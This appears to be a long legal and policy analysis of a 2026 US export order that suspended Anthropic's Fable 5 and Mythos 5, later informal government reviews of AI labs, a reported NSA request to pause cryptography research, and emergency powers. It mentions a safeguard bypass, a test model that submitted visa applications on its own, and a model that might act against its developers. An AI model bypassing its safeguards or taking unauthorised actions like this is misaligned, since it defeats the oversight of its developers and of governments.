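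At about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped service for everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license before any export or transfer of either model to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term "foreign person" covers companies organized abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The license requirement therefore applied to transfers to a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as to one in Toronto.

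Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows roughly where a user is, not the user's citizenship. Anthropic would have had to check the immigration status of every user, including its business customers' employees, and it had no reliable way to do that in real time. Guessing would have been risky because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

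Applying for a license offered no quick relief. BIS asks applicants under the military-intelligence rule to supply everything they know about the military-intelligence users or uses involved. An exporter with one shipment and one buyer can do that, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can say very little because it knows most of them only by an email address and a payment card.

With a few weeks' warning, Anthropic might have verified some American customers and kept serving them. The domestic shutdown thus resulted from the order's speed as well as its breadth. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a complete shutdown may have suited Anthropic politically, because every customer felt the effects.

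### Two accounts of the danger and the warning

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the bypass gave users "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the export controls were a reluctant last resort. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

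Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, saying the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything, and said that the first call included a deadline but no details. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei could be reached. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while the source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

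The dispute is partly over whether Amodei refused to pull the model. He did not agree when officials asked, which they took as a refusal, but he wanted to see the evidence first. Ninety minutes was too short for a company to examine a security report it had not received, let alone build and test a fix.

The evidence on how serious the results in Amazon's report were mostly favors Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could reproduce the report's most serious result. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

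Officials may have been worried about more than this one bypass. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the standard set by Mythos. If only safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking skills from the public, even a small failure could suggest that worse ones would follow. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to fears that an organization in China had already gained access to Mythos. That would explain why officials restricted both models, but it has little to do with Amazon's report.

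### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorizes the Commerce Department to set interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR is the rule on foreign military intelligence.

An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the ECRA provision before. The word "interim" supports the department's position, since it suggests that Congress expected some controls to come before a full rule. But *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), a June 18 letter from two Democratic and two Republican House members, cites another part of section 4817. The members read it as requiring an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology.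 They asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

According to BIS, the military-intelligence rule covers Burma, China, Russia, Venezuela, state sponsors of terrorism and embargoed countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict users everywhere else too, including in Canada and France. He told Anthropic that there was a risk of the models being diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but did not explain which intelligence uses they would serve.

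The government's best defense is that users can easily pass on their access. Someone in Singapore can open an account and let a Chinese agency use it, and Chinese AI companies have used proxy services to reach American models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk, but calls the requirement's worldwide reach unprecedented. But almost any product can pass through a third country, and if that possibility justified a worldwide license requirement, the rule's list of countries would hardly matter.

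Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) likewise found that the use of an is-informed letter was new only in its breadth.

### Whether a model is technology and its use an export

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something BIS can control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might have meant to restrict.

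| What BIS might control | Why it could count as an export | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone who has them can run the model | They stay on Anthropic's servers, so the control mainly affects foreign staff who handle them |
| Dangerous answers | Information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a hacking tool, can be "technology" | Most answers contain nothing of the kind |
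| Any use of the model | A foreign user benefits from its abilities | The user never receives the weights, source code or design |

ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a recipe for a controlled chemical. Lutnick did not identify any item that people need Fable 5 to make or use. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before large language models existed. The January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced covered model weights, not models as such.

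Even if a model is technology, Anthropic must also have released it for access to count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. A release has to reveal the underlying technology. Someone who asks Fable a question learns almost nothing about how Anthropic built the model.

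Rivals use a model's answers for distillation, as Anthropic has often complained, so the government could reply that answers do reveal something. But BIS excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed export rule in the EAR, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code that a programmer wrote. It would be inconsistent to treat access to a chatbot more strictly because someone might copy it with great effort.

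Anthropic could also point to BIS's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 on remote use, which were still on the bureau's website in June. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill is weaker evidence of a gap in BIS's powers, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. BIS can also reverse an old opinion, and because export law is exempt from the APA, the bureau would have to do much less to justify the change in court.

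Some lawyers take the government's side. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting fast once the law applies, but it does not show that the law applies.

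Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. BIS would have had a much stronger case for a narrow order that kept foreign nationals away from the model weights. Such an order would not have affected ordinary customers, but it might have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to improve the safeguards.

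IEEPA would not have solved the problem. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so remote access fits IEEPA better. But the statute contains the exemption for informational materials that defeated the TikTok ban, and the Treasury has no equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### The argument that code is speech

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department, which then controlled encryption exports, refused permission for both the program and his paper describing it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein. It reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose First Amendment protection just because a computer can also run it.

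The Ninth Circuit later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, although other judges still cite it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about encryption source code, and that decision stands. The digital-rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns.

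Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answers that people can read source code but not weights. Even an expert learns nothing from scanning billions of numbers, which serve to make a computer do something. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which nobody considers speech even though handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works. Courts have also allowed restrictions on code they regard as expressive. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

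The most recent appellate ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), takes a middle position. The Third Circuit accepted that code can be protected speech but held that Defense Distributed had not offered enough facts to show that its computer files for 3D-printing guns were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates needs any further sign of expressiveness.

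These cases are about people who wanted to publish code, but Anthropic was not publishing any. Its users received text, which is much easier to recognize as speech than model weights are. Rozenshtein acknowledges that the government could not ban a video game merely because the machine code inside it is unprotected, and that users of AI models might have similar rights.

The government would argue it was regulating a hacking tool, and that users could still get answers from Anthropic's other models. Courts can uphold a restriction on what software does if it serves an important purpose and burdens no more speech than necessary. The June order would have trouble meeting the second requirement because it cut off foreign users who wanted help with a poem or a tax form as well as those who might attack a power grid.

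Anthropic could also have argued retaliation, as it did against the Pentagon. Hegseth celebrated the export order and wrote that it showed he had been right to throw the company out. His post would have been useful evidence of hostility, but Lutnick made the decision, and Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. A judge would also have had to weigh a report from one of Anthropic's investors, which gave the government a reason to act that was unrelated to the company's views.

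### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally take part when BIS reviews an export license application. According to S&P Global, Kessler said is-informed letters do not need those departments' formal approval.

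That answer fits the military-intelligence rule better than it fits section 4817, if the four House members are right that section 4817 requires an interagency process. The department may therefore have to rely mainly on the military-intelligence rule, which was not written for a worldwide ban.

When Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's warning, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handled such evaluations. He did not describe CAISI's findings. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's specialists had a high opinion of the safeguards whose failure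 had supposedly justified the order, although they may have formed it only after the order was issued.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

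On June 2, President Trump signed an order inviting labs to show the government new models before release. Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew that, if they did not cooperate, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Anthropic objected to the process. The letter contained no technical standard, so neither Anthropic nor any other lab could tell how good a model's safeguards had to be.

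### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington to negotiate over the first weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

Lutnick partly lifted the license requirement on June 26, exempting Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The State of AI cites a Reuters report that the annex named more than 100 companies and institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

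Fable 5 remained restricted. The version with fewer safeguards had come back first because the government could choose who used it.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. DW reports that his letter tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says stops the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

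Anthropic published a longer set of promises. It said it would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify the government of serious bypasses of safeguards, assign staff to shared government priorities and set aside a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research. The company had already been doing some of this work for nearly two years.

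These promises are much looser than the terms ZTE accepted in 2018. Anthropic has no government-selected monitor inside the company, and no bank holds a deposit that BIS can seize. The main pressure on Anthropic to keep its promises is the possibility of another letter. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, takes a similar view. Anthropic was also still coordinating with the government on which further organizations could use Mythos 5, though it no longer needed a license to add them.

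### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for managing lawsuits, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Legion was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers who worked from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA and violated IEEPA and the APA, and it sought a preliminary injunction.

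Legion anticipated the argument that Anthropic had chosen to shut the models down. Its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, states that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and was obeying the government under threat. The letter barred the Canadian developers directly, which made this easier to show. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers cloud access to a model, and that the model and its answers are informational materials.

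The APA claim was the least promising because Congress exempted most export decisions from that law. Legion's better argument was that BIS had exceeded its powers, either because remote use is not an export or because ECRA itself protects informational materials.

The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and the court appears to have decided none of these questions. An injunction would then have had nothing to suspend. The government could argue that the case was moot, and Legion could respond that BIS was free to send the same letter again. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but Legion would have a harder time making it than Anthropic would, since BIS might next restrict a model that Legion did not use.

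Legion waited 11 days to file and the episode lasted 18 days, so even a judge as quick as the one in the WeChat case would have ruled too late.

### Effects on customers, rivals and investors

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for less than four days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. All of Anthropic's other models kept working. Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Its users were defending important systems, and organizations in allied countries lost it at the same time as American ones. Neither Anthropic nor the government published a figure for the losses.

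Investors had a lot at stake because Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public. Its shares were not yet trading, so there was no share price to measure the shock, as there had been for Acacia after the ZTE ban. While the order was in force, Herrera and Nolan called it an existential threat, but Anthropic had both models back before the end of the order's third week.

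Rivals had almost three weeks without competition from Fable 5, but they gained less than one might expect. OpenAI had to put its own new model through government reviews, which it called unsustainable. A person familiar with the episode told Axios that the government had created a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would avoid crossing the White House.

The damage abroad may last longer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown at the G7 summit that month as a warning against depending on American technology, and European officials renewed calls for European AI systems. The administration was then running a program to promote American AI exports. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that suddenly cutting foreign users off from the best models showed that officials no longer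 cared about the program's strategy.

### What the order left running

The order halted access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic kept every copy of the weights and did not have to hand them to the government, delete anything or stop training. Its American employees could still use both models inside the company and build their successors on the same American servers.

Lutnick barred Anthropic's foreign employees, except permanent residents, from both models for two weeks, which must have slowed some projects. Axios reported that many of Anthropic's foreign-born workers needed the company's models for their jobs. Those barred could still use older models. A year-long ban would have been far more serious, because the company would have had to reorganize its research around employees' citizenship.

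If officials feared what customers might do with Fable 5, stopping access dealt with most of the danger within hours. It would have done much less against a model that was dangerous inside the lab, for example because its weights might be stolen or it might act against its developers' wishes. Anthropic could also have used Mythos 5 throughout those 18 days to help create a more capable model, and the letter gave BIS no right to know about that work.

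## Government requests to AI labs without a formal order

The June 2026 export order showed every frontier lab that the Commerce Department could take a model offline within hours. Since then, the government has mostly asked labs for what it wants instead of ordering it. President Trump signed an executive order on early access to new models on June 2, signed an accord with six companies on September 29, and announced a task force on October 4. Neither the executive order nor the accord imposes a legal duty on labs. In December, newspapers reported that the NSA had asked labs to stop a whole line of research.

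### Early access under the June 2 order

Trump addressed his instructions in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) to federal agencies. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

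- ask whether a model under development would be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners.

Section 3 of the order adds that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could impose a license requirement on Anthropic ten days later without violating the order. Section 5 also denies companies any right they could enforce in court, so a lab cannot use the order to sue officials who treat the voluntary review as compulsory.

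The order does not specify what happens if the testers need more than 30 days, or if they and the developer disagree about a danger. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but would know it might face legal and financial retaliation. Trump rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review because he thought it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center also doubts that the agencies can do the work, since CISA has lost a third of its staff. The Commerce Department, which acted against Anthropic, has only an advisory role in the tests.

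### OpenAI's staged release and the unpublished framework

In late June, before the agencies had finished the framework, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, OpenAI was to start with a small group of approved organizations while officials looked into security concerns. OpenAI agreed to a staged release. The request came within two weeks of the letter to Anthropic, while Fable 5 was still offline. HSF Kramer calls the government's review "not-so voluntary" because a lab that stays out of it risks sudden export controls.

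On August 4, White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to go over the finished framework. The White House decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with this decision.

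The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because published tests would show attackers which skills worry it most and developers could train their models to score well on them. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still disclose who decides, how long a review takes and how a developer can object.

### The accord of September 29

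The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page document signed by Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls. A company training or deploying frontier models should monitor their capabilities and behavior, including any hacking their developers did not intend. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

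The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Critics objected that the companies had promised little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the pact relies on the words "believe" and "should". Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they need. Londono (2026) is more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* and sees a path toward an industry standard, but also open questions.

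The main gap for emergency power is that the four layers give the government no role. The outside evaluator reports to the company's board, and no official can use the accord to stop a model. The accord could still affect a crisis indirectly, because officials could cite a broken promise as proof that a lab was not cooperating, even though no court would enforce the promise.

Trump signed another executive order the same day, but it only changed the government's vocabulary. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), it replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Official statements have since called AI labs "SI companies".

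### The Super Intelligence Force and Michael's warning

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to work out how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, help lead it. Trump said the group would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

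The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to finish its work. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

Its leaders nevertheless warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for labs to tell the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

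With no new rules planned, any penalty would have to come from powers that agencies already had. In an interview with The Information the day after the meeting, Michael agreed that export controls, one such power, were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of technology, and added that the Justice Department could also bring cases. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) also reports his account of June, in which Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model.

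Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had hinted at the same thing before Congress in July. Michael went further by treating export controls as a general means of discipline. Under export law, a lab's unhelpfulness is not a reason to require a license, so a lab challenging a future letter would probably quote Michael's interview.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online payments, messages and passwords secret. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They reported no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their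 Models Found* (2026).

The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, and that it wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request at that point (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

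In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The labs said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new standards for resisting quantum computers. They planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

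The statement does not mention a pause or a request for one. The labs argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) interprets this as resistance to restricting such research.

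Even so, the labs described steps that resemble parts of the reported request. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They may have agreed to a narrower version of what the NSA wanted or chosen these precautions themselves.

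*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article published on December 6 (VandeHei, 2026), gave a broader account. The administration and the labs had been discussing the problem since the summer, and Google was involved to a lesser extent. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, but it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

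The article also describes NSA scrutiny of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If true, the review is much closer to licensing than the June order allows. But VandeHei did not name a source, model or lab for this claim, or explain what "rejected" meant. Officials might have threatened an export order, or shown a lab a serious flaw that its staff then wanted to fix.

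On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports of a pause request and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Its statement about AI as a whole does not settle what it asked for, because an agency could request a pause in one field without slowing AI in general. The table separates the public record from claims that rest on unnamed sources.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
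| The labs found weaknesses and told the government | Statements by both labs and by federal agencies |
| The labs consulted officials about disclosure and restricted access to the findings | The labs' joint statement |
| The administration asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6 | Press reports summarized by HSF Kramer |
| The NSA asked two labs to pause cryptography research and use a small team | Unnamed people who spoke to The New York Times; disputed by the NSA |
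| The labs paused | Not established |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, without a named source |

### The voluntary review of cryptography papers around 1980

The NSA had faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing strong ciphers. In 1977, NSA employee Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' society, that publishing such work could violate arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. In 1978, the Justice Department advised that applying those rules to scientists' cryptography papers would be an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

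The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, looked for an agreement instead. At the NSA's urging, the American Council on Education convened a group of academics and officials that recommended a voluntary system in 1981. Authors would send their papers to the agency before publication, and the agency could suggest changes and explain why. An advisory committee with outside members would consider disagreements. Authors could publish over the agency's objection or refuse to take part at all. George Davida, a computer scientist who had once received a secrecy order on a cipher he invented, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage research.

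Many researchers took part, and the NSA objected to only a small share of the papers it reviewed. Public cryptography still developed into the methods that now protect the internet.

Researchers in 1981 were also under pressure, since export law was in the background, as it is now, and Inman had raised the possibility of legislation. But they could read the terms of the review, ask for reasons and take a dispute to people outside the agency. They also kept control of their research, because the review began only when they had something to publish. The reported 2026 request would have stopped the research itself, and nobody has published its terms.

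The change may be partly justified. A paper in 1981 usually proposed a new cipher or found a flaw in one that few people used. If a lab's model finds a weakness in the cryptography protecting banks, the finding is dangerous immediately, and a thief could take it long before anyone writes a paper. The government can also reach agreement far more easily with two or three companies than with hundreds of professors, which makes informal control more effective and leaves fewer people in a position to object.

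### Fast cooperation or pressure without review

The favorable view is that quiet cooperation is the best way to deal with a danger like this. The labs knew about the weaknesses first, and no rule discussed so far required them to tell anyone. The NSA has experts who could understand the findings. A formal order might have exposed the problem to adversaries before anyone could fix it, and it would have required officials to apply export rules written for shipments to a research finding. VandeHei concludes that the government's handling looks like "smart, proactive thinking". HSF Kramer suggests that a company facing export controls may get faster and better results by cooperating than by suing.

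The less favorable view is that a request has much of the effect of an order, because after June a lab that refuses could reasonably expect a license requirement on its best model. Yet officials making a request do not have to find facts, cite a law, set an end date or tell Congress. Customers may never learn why a model is late, and smaller labs cannot check whether officials treat them the same way as their larger rivals. The Brennan Center adds that influential people around Trump could intervene in decisions about models, and that developers can plead their case to him directly.

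The cryptography case looks more like cooperation than submission. The labs went to the government themselves, the reported request concerned one narrow field, and the labs published an argument against slowing research while they were working with the NSA. OpenAI's staged release fits the second view better, because officials asked for it while a competitor's model was offline under an export order.

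Informal pressure could also undermine the cooperation it depends on. The government learned of the weaknesses because the labs reported them. If a report leads to a secret demand to stop work, a lab may delay its next report or stop running tests that might reveal a problem. Published terms for such requests would reduce that risk. For example, officials could promise to give written reasons within a few days and to end a pause after a fixed period unless they issued a formal order. The technical details could stay classified.

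### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance policies offered through the National Rifle Association (NRA). After a school shooting in 2018, she published letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to gun groups. The NRA alleged that she also privately told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped insuring such groups.

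Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticize and try to persuade, but may not use their power to punish or suppress speech. A plaintiff must point to conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to do that. Courts look at four things in particular:

- the official's words and tone;
- whether the official has power over the recipient;
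- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

None of these is decisive alone. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, and it let the claim proceed even though some of the insurance policies broke the law. Vullo could enforce insurance law, but she could not offer leniency in exchange for help against a group whose views she opposed.

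A lab could make a plausible argument under this test. BIS has real power over the lab, the June order showed how quickly BIS can act, and Michael publicly linked export controls to cooperation. The NSA's lack of general authority to regulate AI research would not necessarily protect it from such a claim. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, even though the commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. The distributors knew it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists.

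The government would have two strong answers to a coercion claim. First, *Vullo* protects speech. Publishing a mathematical finding is clearly speech, but using thousands of chips to search for weaknesses is closer to conduct, and a staged product release falls in between. Second, officials may generally threaten to use a lawful power for its proper purpose. If BIS could lawfully have restricted the model or the research, warning a lab of this would be ordinary enforcement. The claim would then depend heavily on whether remote access to a model is an export, which is unsettled.

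The wording of the request, which the public has not seen, could determine whether it was persuasion or coercion. "Please pause while we examine this" is persuasion, even from a powerful agency, but adding a reference to what happened to Fable 5 would probably make it coercion.

Few people could bring such a case. A lab would have to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs for its next release. Customers would have trouble showing that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Court dismissed a suit over federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not adequately trace the removal of their posts to that pressure. The companies had their own reasons for removing content, as a lab does for delaying a risky model.

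Winning damages from officials is also difficult. After the NRA won at the Supreme Court, an appeals court dismissed its damages claim in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for Vullo to be personally liable. Officials cannot use that defense against an injunction, but a court can block a demand only if someone knows about it and challenges it.

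## Emergency powers not yet used on a frontier lab

If a lab refused an informal request, the government might issue an order under an emergency law. The two broadest laws it could use are the Defense Production Act (DPA) and IEEPA. No president has used either one to stop or redirect a frontier lab's work. President Biden issued an order in 2023 that used the DPA to make labs report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

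### Priority orders and allocation

Title I of the DPA lets the president put defense orders ahead of all others. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. If they used it on a lab, the government would get faster access to the same product other customers buy, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

Title I also gives the president two much stronger powers. He can make a company accept a contract it does not want, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that presidents have barely used it since then.

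The president can use the Defense Production Act without first declaring an emergency. The act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based", according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025). The Trump administration reads the term broadly. In October 2026 it used the act's funding powers to put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026).

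The test is stricter for controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market.

A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. If it obeys, the DPA protects it from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays. But the government can no longer use the DPA to take a company's property. Congress let the 1950 act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

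### An existing model on new terms

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, he could have been demanding either of two things. The milder demand was for the existing version of Claude without the contract terms that barred certain uses.

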